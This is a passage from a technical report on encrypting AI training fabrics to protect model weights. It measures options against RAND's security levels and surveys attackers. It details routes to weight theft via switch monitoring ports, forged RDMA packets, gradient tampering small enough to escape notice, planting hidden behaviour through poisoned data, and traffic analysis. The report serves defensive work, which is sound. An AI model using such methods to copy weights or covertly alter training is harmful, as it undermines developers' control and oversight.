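CISA allows more exceptions at the Advanced grade. An operator using InfiniBand could argue that it cannot encrypt its fabric, but an operator using RoCE with cards that can encrypt would find that harder to argue. CISA also refers agencies to guidance on whether to encrypt or decrypt traffic they need to inspect. Debugging could therefore justify an exception, but the operator would have to show that it needs readable packets.

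Other government guidance covers internal traffic. According to CISA, a White House budget office memorandum requires agencies to encrypt all network traffic as soon as practicable. The *Zero Trust Maturity Networks Pillar* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, uses CISA's grades, and its guidance includes encrypting internal traffic. The more specific rules that CMS lists under traffic encryption deal mainly with public websites, approved cryptography and connections between data centers. CMS notes that the list is incomplete, but the listed rules are little help to the operator of a GPU cluster.

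### SL3

At SL3, RAND adds no new requirement for encrypting weights in transit. It does require 802.1X, which Oracle uses to control admission to its RoCE fabrics. An InfiniBand operator would need an alternative, such as Oracle's fixed topology file.

Two other SL3 measures make a plaintext fabric harder to justify. In the first, RAND wants authorised staff to work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, and rules out direct read access to any copy. On a plaintext fabric, a network engineer who can configure a switch to copy traffic to a monitoring port can read the weights without using those interfaces.

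RAND accepts one interface that lets researchers run any code on the weights, as long as the total output per year stays below about 1% of the weights' size. For a 2 TB model, that is 20 GB. A monitoring port copying a busy 400 Gb/s link would reach that annual limit in 0.4 seconds. RAND also advises operators to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, because a thief could store each weight in 4 bits or take only part of the model. That would lower the limit to 2 GB, which the port would reach in 0.04 seconds.

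RAND suggests that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. In the rail layout, each rail carries an eighth of the model, so two monitoring ports on different rails could collect a quarter.

Encryption between NICs would close this gap, but MACsec would not, because the switch still handles plaintext. An operator could also try to qualify under another option, which lets engineers handle weights freely on an isolated network. For this option, RAND requires the operator to disable all external connections and stop storage devices from entering or leaving the room, which would be difficult in a hall where technicians regularly replace disks.

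The other measure requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. RAND raises the number to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the locked hall is the only thing that stops someone from reading traffic on the fabric, the operator has one layer. Encryption would add a second, but partitions would not, because they don't stop a tap. The trusted-channel reading is therefore plausible at SL2 but hard to maintain at SL3.

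### SL4 and SL5

The only measure RAND adds at SL4 for weights in transport and use is confidential computing "when available". RAND wrote in 2024 that the technology was still nascent on GPUs and might not be ready for production, but included it because the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

RAND sets three conditions for the trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of the hardware in which the code runs:

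- It must resist physical attacks, which GPU versions did not do in 2024.
- It must generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key must never leave it.
- It must run only signed code that someone has audited, and that code may output the model's answers but not its weights.

These conditions suit a trained model running inference on one machine. Sharded training conflicts with the third condition because every accelerator has to send its part of the weights to the others. If each accelerator has its own TEE, the weights leave the TEE during every all-gather, and only encryption between accelerators protects them. A TEE that covers a whole rack, as on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, protects the weights only inside that rack.

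The second condition also needs adapting, because accelerators in different TEEs must share or agree on a key before they can read each other's shards. RAND does not explain how they should do this during training.

Moving encryption into the NIC creates another difficulty at SL4, where RAND requires a source-code audit of all hardware and identifies network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. A NIC that encrypts weights handles both the plaintext and the keys, so the operator would need strong evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

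For SL5, one of the two ways RAND offers to store weights is on a completely isolated network, where it expects most training to take place. RAND requires encryption for information that leaves this network, but adds no rule for traffic inside it. It also asks for protection equivalent to that for the government's most sensitive compartmented information. That comparison could support leaving traffic unencrypted inside an approved room, but the operator would still have to meet the requirements from SL2 to SL4.

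The second is to keep the weights inside specialised hardware modules that cannot output them. RAND knows of no existing version for AI, and it lists as an open question whether and how such modules should synchronise weights across GPUs during training.

### The SL5 draft's rule for accelerators

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues answer more directly in the SL5 Task Force's draft, version 0.1 of March 2026. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated its web edition in June but kept the version number and the wording of *SC-8(1) Cryptographic Protection*, the control on encrypting data in transit.

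In that control, Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in a weight enclave to encrypt all data they send over "chip-to-chip interconnects". They also require end-to-end encryption to protect the data from the host, meaning the server's processor and operating system. Operators need both because encrypting data only on the cable doesn't keep it from the host.

The stated purpose of the draft's interconnect control is to protect data between accelerators "during distributed operation", and a related control requires accelerators to authenticate one another before exchanging data over local, remote or network connections. That wording describes accelerators in different servers as well as those in the same one. An operator might still conclude that the training fabric is exempt, because the interconnect control gives NVLink, UALink and custom fabrics as examples and does not mention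 InfiniBand or RoCE. NVLink and UALink are scale-up interconnects.

Even if "interconnect" meant only NVLink, the requirement for protection from the host would cover the training fabric. A shard travelling from accelerator A to accelerator B in another server would have to follow roughly these steps:

1. A and B prove their identities and firmware to each other, using keys built into the chips. They don't rely on either server's operating system.
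2. A encrypts the shard in memory that the host cannot read.
3. A gives the host access to the encrypted copy, and the NIC sends it across the fabric.
4. B's NIC writes the encrypted copy into B's memory.
5. B blocks the host's access to that memory and then decrypts the shard.

Encryption in the NIC would not be enough, because the NIC would have to read the plaintext shard from A's memory across the server's internal bus. The draft requires the accelerator to encrypt data before exporting it anywhere the host can reach, and to keep its keys in its own secure storage. The draft recognises only two security domains here, the accelerator's secure environment and the host system, so the NIC most naturally belongs with the host, even if it has its own processor.

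NIC encryption could still be useful as an additional layer, because IPsec between the NICs would hide the RoCE headers, which encryption in the accelerators leaves readable.

The table compares the types of encryption for a fabric that carries weights. The SL3 row covers only the rule against reading weights outside approved interfaces, and the SL4 row assumes one TEE per accelerator.

| Requirement | Isolation only | MACsec | NIC to NIC | Accelerator to accelerator |
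|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Enough on a trusted network | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| SL2, trusted-channel reading | Enough in a guarded hall | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| SL2, literal reading | Not enough | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| SL3, approved interfaces | Not enough unless the network is fully isolated | Not enough, because switches see plaintext | Enough for the fabric | Enough for the fabric |
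| SL4, confidential computing | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Enough for the fabric |
| SL5 draft, SC-8(1) | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Enough if the accelerator also controls the host's access |

Operators can't simply buy accelerators that meet the draft's requirements today. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a TEE in the server's processor to isolate memory and verify code, but the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. They list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question and urge companies to approach chipmakers early because new hardware security features take years to develop. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

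The accelerator rule applies only inside weight enclaves. The rest of the SL5 network can span several sites, and each connection between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The draft so far covers only measures that need long preparation, so a later version could add rules for ordinary network encryption inside a site.

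### What laboratories have promised

Most large AI developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights in some way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts 11 company policies that include weight security. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) summarises commitments such as controls based on RAND's levels, measures against data theft, layered security and zero-trust principles. An operator could apply any of these to its fabric, but an outsider can't tell from a heading such as "zero trust" whether it has.

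According to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security "generally aligned" with RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. It recommends about SL4 for models that can carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. The article expresses doubt that the company has credible plans to reach these levels.

Estimates of what companies have achieved range from about SL2 to SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that DeepMind says it has implemented SL2, which its author finds credible. The author guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2, but notes that OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it can withstand. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies broadly at SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's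 Mythos Preview model. These estimates cover whole companies, so they are poor evidence about any one network. A company could have strong access controls and good guards and still send weights across its fabric in plaintext.

Interest in the higher levels is growing. Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* added five similar levels, which RAND describes as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", for protecting research methods. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and several Anthropic staff for contributing. Their involvement shows that people at these companies have discussed encryption between accelerators, but the draft states that the people it names don't necessarily endorse everything in it, and contributing didn't commit either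 company to SC-8(1).

Whether DeepMind's SL2 claim holds may depend on which of the two readings applies. Google Cloud excludes ICI, the network that joins its TPU accelerators, from its published promise to encrypt data in transit. If DeepMind trains on TPUs and ICI carries plaintext weights between servers, the claim is consistent with the trusted-channel reading but not with the literal one. Google hasn't published enough to settle the matter, but it could do so by stating whether ICI traffic is encrypted in the clusters DeepMind uses.

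## Which attackers an unencrypted fabric leaves unaddressed

A laboratory that says it has reached one of RAND's security levels is claiming that it can stop certain attackers. RAND grades attackers by their people, time and money. Whether fabric encryption helps also depends on whether the attacker is outside the network, on another customer's server, at a cable or in control of a switch.

### RAND's five attacker classes

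RAND defines each class of operational capacity by the size of a single operation:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, criminal syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
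| OC3, insiders | Fewer resources and less expertise than a syndicate | Varies | Varies | Access to sensitive systems |
| OC4, leading state agencies | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5, the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

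RAND puts insiders in the same class as syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a few at OC5.

The budgets can make advanced attacks look rarer than they are. RAND points out that a state reuses its tools, so each further operation costs much less than the first. An agency that had already built equipment to record 800 Gb/s links would mainly have to pay to get it into another data hall.

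### Intruders from outside

Encrypting the fabric would not slow down a remote attacker who has not yet broken into anything, because the fabric normally has no route to the internet. At this stage, the attacker targets passwords, unpatched software and employees.

Attackers often break into a poorly protected system first and work inwards. In the breach of the American retailer Target, they reached the company's network through a heating and ventilation contractor's access. In a cluster, they would aim for the management network, where engineers configure the switches. With a network engineer's credentials, an attacker could make a switch copy its traffic to a monitoring port. End-to-end encryption would make the copies unreadable, but link encryption would not.

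A remote attacker must also get the data out. At 1 Gb/s, the 2 TB of weights in the trillion-parameter example would take about four and a half hours. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that theft stays impractical even if nobody detects it. They let the operator choose the limit. At 1 Mb/s, the same 2 TB would take 185 days. But the limit would not stop a recorder attached to a cable inside the enclave from capturing data. An operator that relies on such a limit therefore has more reason to encrypt the fabric.

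### Another customer on the same fabric

A hostile customer has root access to a server that it rents legitimately. An OC2 attacker could probably afford to rent one for at least a few days. As long as the switches enforce isolation, they deliver none of the laboratory's packets to that server, so encrypting the packets makes no difference to this attacker.

A configuration mistake can break isolation. If an operator accidentally puts the hostile customer's NIC in the laboratory's partition, the switches still would not send the customer packets addressed to other servers, but the customer could now send requests to read or write those servers' memory. The memory keys should block such requests, but *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found InfiniBand's existing protections insufficient and demonstrated unauthorised access to memory.

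MACsec would not help after such a mistake, because the customer's server is a legitimate device on its own cable and the switch would decrypt its requests and pass them on. With end-to-end encryption, the laboratory's NICs could reject the requests because the customer lacks the right key. The customer could still flood the NICs with junk traffic. In a talk on encrypting data center traffic, Michio Honda (2025) of the University of Edinburgh cites both shared networks and the use of equipment from several vendors as reasons data centers need end-to-end encryption.

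### An intruder on a training server

Encryption does little against someone who controls a server in the training job, because the server has both the decrypted data and the keys.

In the trillion-parameter run with full sharding, every server receives almost the whole model each time the software gathers it. An intruder with root access on one server could copy each layer from the accelerators' memory as it arrives. Separate IPsec keys for every pair of NICs would not limit the theft, since that server is supposed to receive every shard.

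How engineers divide the model matters more here. In the pipeline layout with 64 stages, each server holds and receives only its own stage, about 31 GB of weights, so the intruder would have to break into 64 servers to steal the whole model from memory.

Confidential computing is the main technical defence, but it is open to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. An attacker combines operations that the accelerator is allowed to perform individually but that leak data together. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. One approach the researchers consider promising is to run only programs that someone has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination.

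### Insiders

Whether encryption stops an insider depends on the person's job. A technician who can reach the cables but has no passwords could tap them, but either link or end-to-end encryption would make the recording useless. A network engineer can read traffic inside the switches, so only end-to-end encryption would help. Neither kind stops an administrator of the training servers from reading the weights from memory.

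The technician doesn't have to be a committed spy. RAND explains that an agency recruiting an employee can hide who it is and what it wants, and invent a story that suits the employee's beliefs. It might tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that it wants more openness, or pay someone to "try out" a new product. Attackers can also pose as staff. At a bank in London, people pretending to be overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded what employees typed.

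Encryption also requires someone to manage the keys, which are themselves worth stealing. RAND is particularly concerned about the emergency access to encryption keys that some companies give administrators or legal staff, which can bypass many other defences. A key manager for the fabric would still need recorded traffic to decrypt, so the operator should keep that job separate from network administration. Stealing the weights this way would then take two dishonest people.

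### Landlords and cloud providers

A landlord that provides only the building, power and cooling is in much the same position as the technician, because its staff may be able to reach the cables. Link encryption protects against them if the laboratory runs its own switches. If the landlord runs the switches too, the laboratory needs end-to-end encryption.

A cloud provider also controls the servers, and often the NICs that hold the keys. AWS's fabric encryption protects a customer from other customers and from someone tapping a cable, but the customer has to trust the design of AWS's own Nitro hardware for protection from AWS. To depend less on the provider, a customer would need accelerators that encrypt the data themselves, hold keys the provider cannot obtain and prove which software they are running.

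Governments can put pressure on either kind of company. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, but it warns that laboratories will find it much harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. Encrypting the fabric would do little against soldiers who could order the staff to log in.

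### Implanted hardware

A supplier, or someone who intercepts a delivery, can tamper with equipment before the operator installs it. RAND describes reports from 2015 that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network devices on their way to Syria's state telecommunications company, implanted malware and sent them on. The agency's access reportedly extended into the country's mobile phone network.

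RAND's experts thought this kind of hardware attack would be much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack relationships with manufacturers and a lasting presence in the supply chain. Small implants can be cheap, though. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

Link encryption stops an implant in an ordinary network cable or optical module from reading the data, because the NIC or switch port encrypts it first. If the modules do the encrypting, as Marvell's do for links between data centers, an implanted module can read the plaintext. An implanted switch can read it under either kind of link encryption, but not under end-to-end encryption. An implanted NIC can read data encrypted between NICs, so only encryption between accelerators would protect against it. Nothing on the fabric helps if the accelerator itself is compromised.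 Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies the chip during manufacture can bypass all its other security mechanisms.

An implant would also have to get the weights out, and a switch with no internet connection can't easily send 2 TB anywhere. The implant could more easily alter gradients or leak something small, such as a key.

### What encryption stops

The classes in this table are estimates based on RAND's definitions. RAND does not rate attackers by their position on a fabric.

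| Attacker | Likely class | What plaintext gives them | Link encryption | End-to-end, NIC to NIC | What neither stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder with no foothold | OC1–OC5 | Nothing | No help | No help | Theft of passwords or exposed checkpoints |
| Network engineer, or intruder with an engineer's credentials | OC3–OC5 | Weights and gradients; can alter updates | No help | Stops reading and altering | Blocking traffic, traffic analysis |
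| Another customer with root access | OC2–OC5 | Nothing unless isolation fails; then access to memory | No help | Stops forged requests | Flooding |
| Intruder on a server in the job | OC2–OC5 | Little that the server doesn't already hold | No help | No help | Copying weights from memory, sending false gradients |
| Technician, or landlord without control of switches | OC3–OC5 | Weights and gradients; can alter updates with an inline device | Stops reading and altering | Stops reading and altering | Theft of disks, tampering with servers |
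| Cloud provider that controls servers and NICs | OC3–OC5 | Little that it could not get elsewhere | No help | No help | Reading data in the server or NIC |
| Implanted cable or optical module | OC4–OC5 | Weights and gradients; can alter updates | Stops both, unless the module does the encrypting | Stops reading and altering | Blocking traffic, traffic analysis |
| Implanted switch | OC4–OC5 | Weights and gradients; can alter updates | No help | Stops reading and altering | Blocking traffic, traffic analysis |
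| Implanted NIC | OC4–OC5 | Little that it doesn't already handle | No help | No help | Reading and altering data before encryption |

"Stops altering" means the receiver detects and discards any altered packet. The entries for weights apply only if the layout sends weights over the fabric.

### Easier ways to steal the weights

Most attackers who want a model's weights would do better to look for a checkpoint than to tap the fabric. RAND lists checkpoints left over from training among the copies that a security team may forget about, along with backups and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data through an access token that gave more permissions than intended. That is 19 times the size of the weights in the trillion-parameter example, and the data could be reached without entering a data center.

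| | Copying a checkpoint | Tapping the fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in the hall | Not needed with the right credentials | Needed |
| Data to collect | One set of files, 2 TB | About 248 GB from each of eight rails |
| Work afterwards | Little, if the files are unencrypted | Sorting packets and reassembling the weights |
| Traces | An entry in the access log, if there is one | A short outage or a slight loss of light |
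| Main defences | Encrypted storage, few copies, strict access control | Encrypted fabric, guards and inspections |

Experts RAND consulted in 2025 rated exposed credentials and misconfigured systems as feasible routes for every class of attacker, including OC1, the least capable. They were assessing theft of research methods, but the same mistakes can expose checkpoints. Exploiting them takes far less planning than tapping a fibre in a guarded hall.

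An operator that has unencrypted checkpoints, or doesn't know how many copies exist, should fix those problems before it encrypts the fabric. But having more urgent problems is a poor reason never to encrypt it, because RAND also warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a company from the others. Almost 12% of more than 20,000 published US data breaches involved some physical element, though that figure covers all industries and may include anything from stolen laptops to break-ins.

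Once the operator has secured its checkpoints, the fabric may be the easiest place left to find the whole model in plaintext. This matters most from SL3 upwards, where the attackers include insiders. If the operator's NICs can already encrypt at full speed, encrypting the fabric mainly takes engineers' time, since the slowdown should be under 1% for large messages.

Known thefts offer little guidance. In 2024, RAND knew of one or perhaps two leaks of models that were among the best then available. It cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, which leaked after the companies shared copies with outsiders. RAND's examples of eavesdropping are a laser microphone and a flaw in Zoom, and neither involves a training fabric.

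A lack of publicly reported attacks is weak evidence that fabrics are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A passive tap would be especially hard to discover afterwards because it doesn't log in to anything. Some attacks through the servers could also leave no record. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists data accesses that nobody can audit among RDMA's security problems.

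### Forged packets

Some attackers would rather change a model than steal it. A plaintext fabric makes this possible because a NIC cannot reliably verify who sent a packet. It checks numbers in the packet's header, such as the connection number, sequence number and memory key, and accepts the packet if they are correct, even if an attacker sent it.

Rothenberger and colleagues used weaknesses of this kind to impersonate a legitimate sender and inject packets into other machines' connections, and showed that an attacker could also disrupt service. The attackers they considered included people in the network and people on the servers at either end. Taranov (2021), one of the researchers, counts ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight possible mitigations. Heer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that RoCE's own checks are insufficient and that existing connections are easy to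 hijack.

In *sRDMA*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a protocol that adds authentication and encryption to RDMA, using secret keys that the two ends share. They built it on programmable NICs, which do the cryptography so that the data can keep its direct path to memory. IPsec in a modern NIC offers similar protection for RoCE.

Encryption between NICs does not stop some attacks from within a server. *NeVerMore* (2022) describes how a user without administrator rights who shares a machine with the victim can inject packets into any RDMA connection on that machine's NIC, even RoCE connections protected by IPsec. The encryption can show which machine sent a packet, but the attacker's packets come from the same machine as the victim's. A laboratory that gives each training job its own servers is less exposed to this attack than one whose researchers share them.

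### Whether anyone would notice an altered gradient

The four accelerators in the earlier example had gradient entries of 3, 5, 2 and 4, which sum to 14. A compromised switch could tamper with their exchange in several ways.

If the switch makes a large change, turning the 3 into 3,000, the sum becomes 3,011. Training software usually limits the overall size of the gradient, and engineers watch that size along with the model's error. They would probably see a spike, though they might blame a faulty chip.

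If the sum changes after the addition and the switch sends 15 to one accelerator and 14 to the others, the copies of the model begin to differ. Engineers can detect this by comparing checksums of the copies, but a run that shards the parameters across all the accelerators may have no second copy to compare.

If the switch changes the 3 to a 4 before adding, every accelerator receives 15. All the copies are still identical, so comparing them does not reveal the change.

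A small change could still matter if the attacker repeated it. Gradients vary at random from one batch of text to the next. If the random part of an entry is typically about 0.01 and the attacker adds 0.001 at every step, nobody would notice the addition in a single step. Over 10,000 steps, though, the random part averages out to about 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001, while the attacker's addition still averages 0.001, ten times as much. The damage might be limited, because training would counteract the change as the altered parameter began to hurt the model's results.

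Slowing a run down or spoiling it would therefore be easier than giving the model a chosen hidden behaviour. An attacker attempting the latter would have to calculate what changes to make, match them to the right parameters and insert them into packets at 400 Gb/s. Planting misleading text in the training data looks like a more practical way to create such a behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to screen all outside data for these attacks, but they describe reliable detection as an unsolved research problem.

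End-to-end encryption with authentication would stop all three changes by a switch, but an intruder on a training server could still calculate a false gradient and send it with a valid tag.

During reinforcement learning, weights are also vulnerable on their way to inference workers. If an attacker altered them, the workers would generate answers with a slightly different model from the one the trainer was updating. Engineers could catch this by comparing checksums of the weights at both ends, as long as the attacker could not alter the checksums too.

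### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the contents of packets but not how much data crosses a link or when. In the trillion-parameter run, someone watching one encrypted link into a server could learn a good deal:

1. The link delivers about 744 GB per training step, after subtracting the small overhead of encryption. If the other seven links carry the same amount, the server receives about 6 TB.
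2. Full sharding involves two gathers of the weights and one exchange of gradients. Dividing by three gives about 2 TB of weights, or one trillion parameters at two bytes each.
3. The traffic arrives in 300 bursts per step. With three exchanges per layer, the model has 100 layers.
4. Each step takes 23 seconds. If the observer knows that the cluster has 1,024 GPUs and how fast they run, the number of tokens per step is about 23 × 1,024 × 10¹⁵ / (6 × 10¹²), or 3.9 million.
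5. At that pace, a run of 100 days has about 376,000 steps and uses about 1.5 trillion tokens.

These estimates depend on guessing the layout correctly. If each parameter took one byte, the same amount of traffic would imply two trillion parameters. Bursts can also overlap, which makes them harder to count. But an observer who watched for weeks could test guesses against the traffic pattern. All-to-all exchanges would suggest a mixture-of-experts model, and uneven traffic to different servers might show which experts the model uses most.

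RAND's 2026 report covers algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better, including model architecture. RAND judges how hard an insight is to protect partly by whether outsiders can infer it from external signals. For example, they might work out part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. Traffic on the fabric could also be used to infer the architecture.

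Insights are also small enough that a switch with an implant could leak them through a channel far too slow for the model weights. The estimates above, for example, fit in a few hundred bytes. A limit on outgoing bandwidth would therefore not do much to prevent such leaks.

Traffic patterns probably would not reveal the most valuable insights. RAND notes that a subtle training trick may leave no sign visible to outsiders, and the same should be true of a better way to select training data. Learning that a competitor's model has 100 layers is useful, but an attacker would still know little about how to train it. An attacker who can read traffic on a plaintext fabric learns much more, because the weights themselves can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

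An operator could hide the pattern by sending dummy packets whenever a link would otherwise be idle. In this run, transfers keep each link busy for 15 of every 23 seconds, so about a third of its capacity would go to this padding. The dummy packets would use power and could delay real ones in the switches. The padding would probably slow training more than encryption would, and the information it protects is worth far less than the weights.
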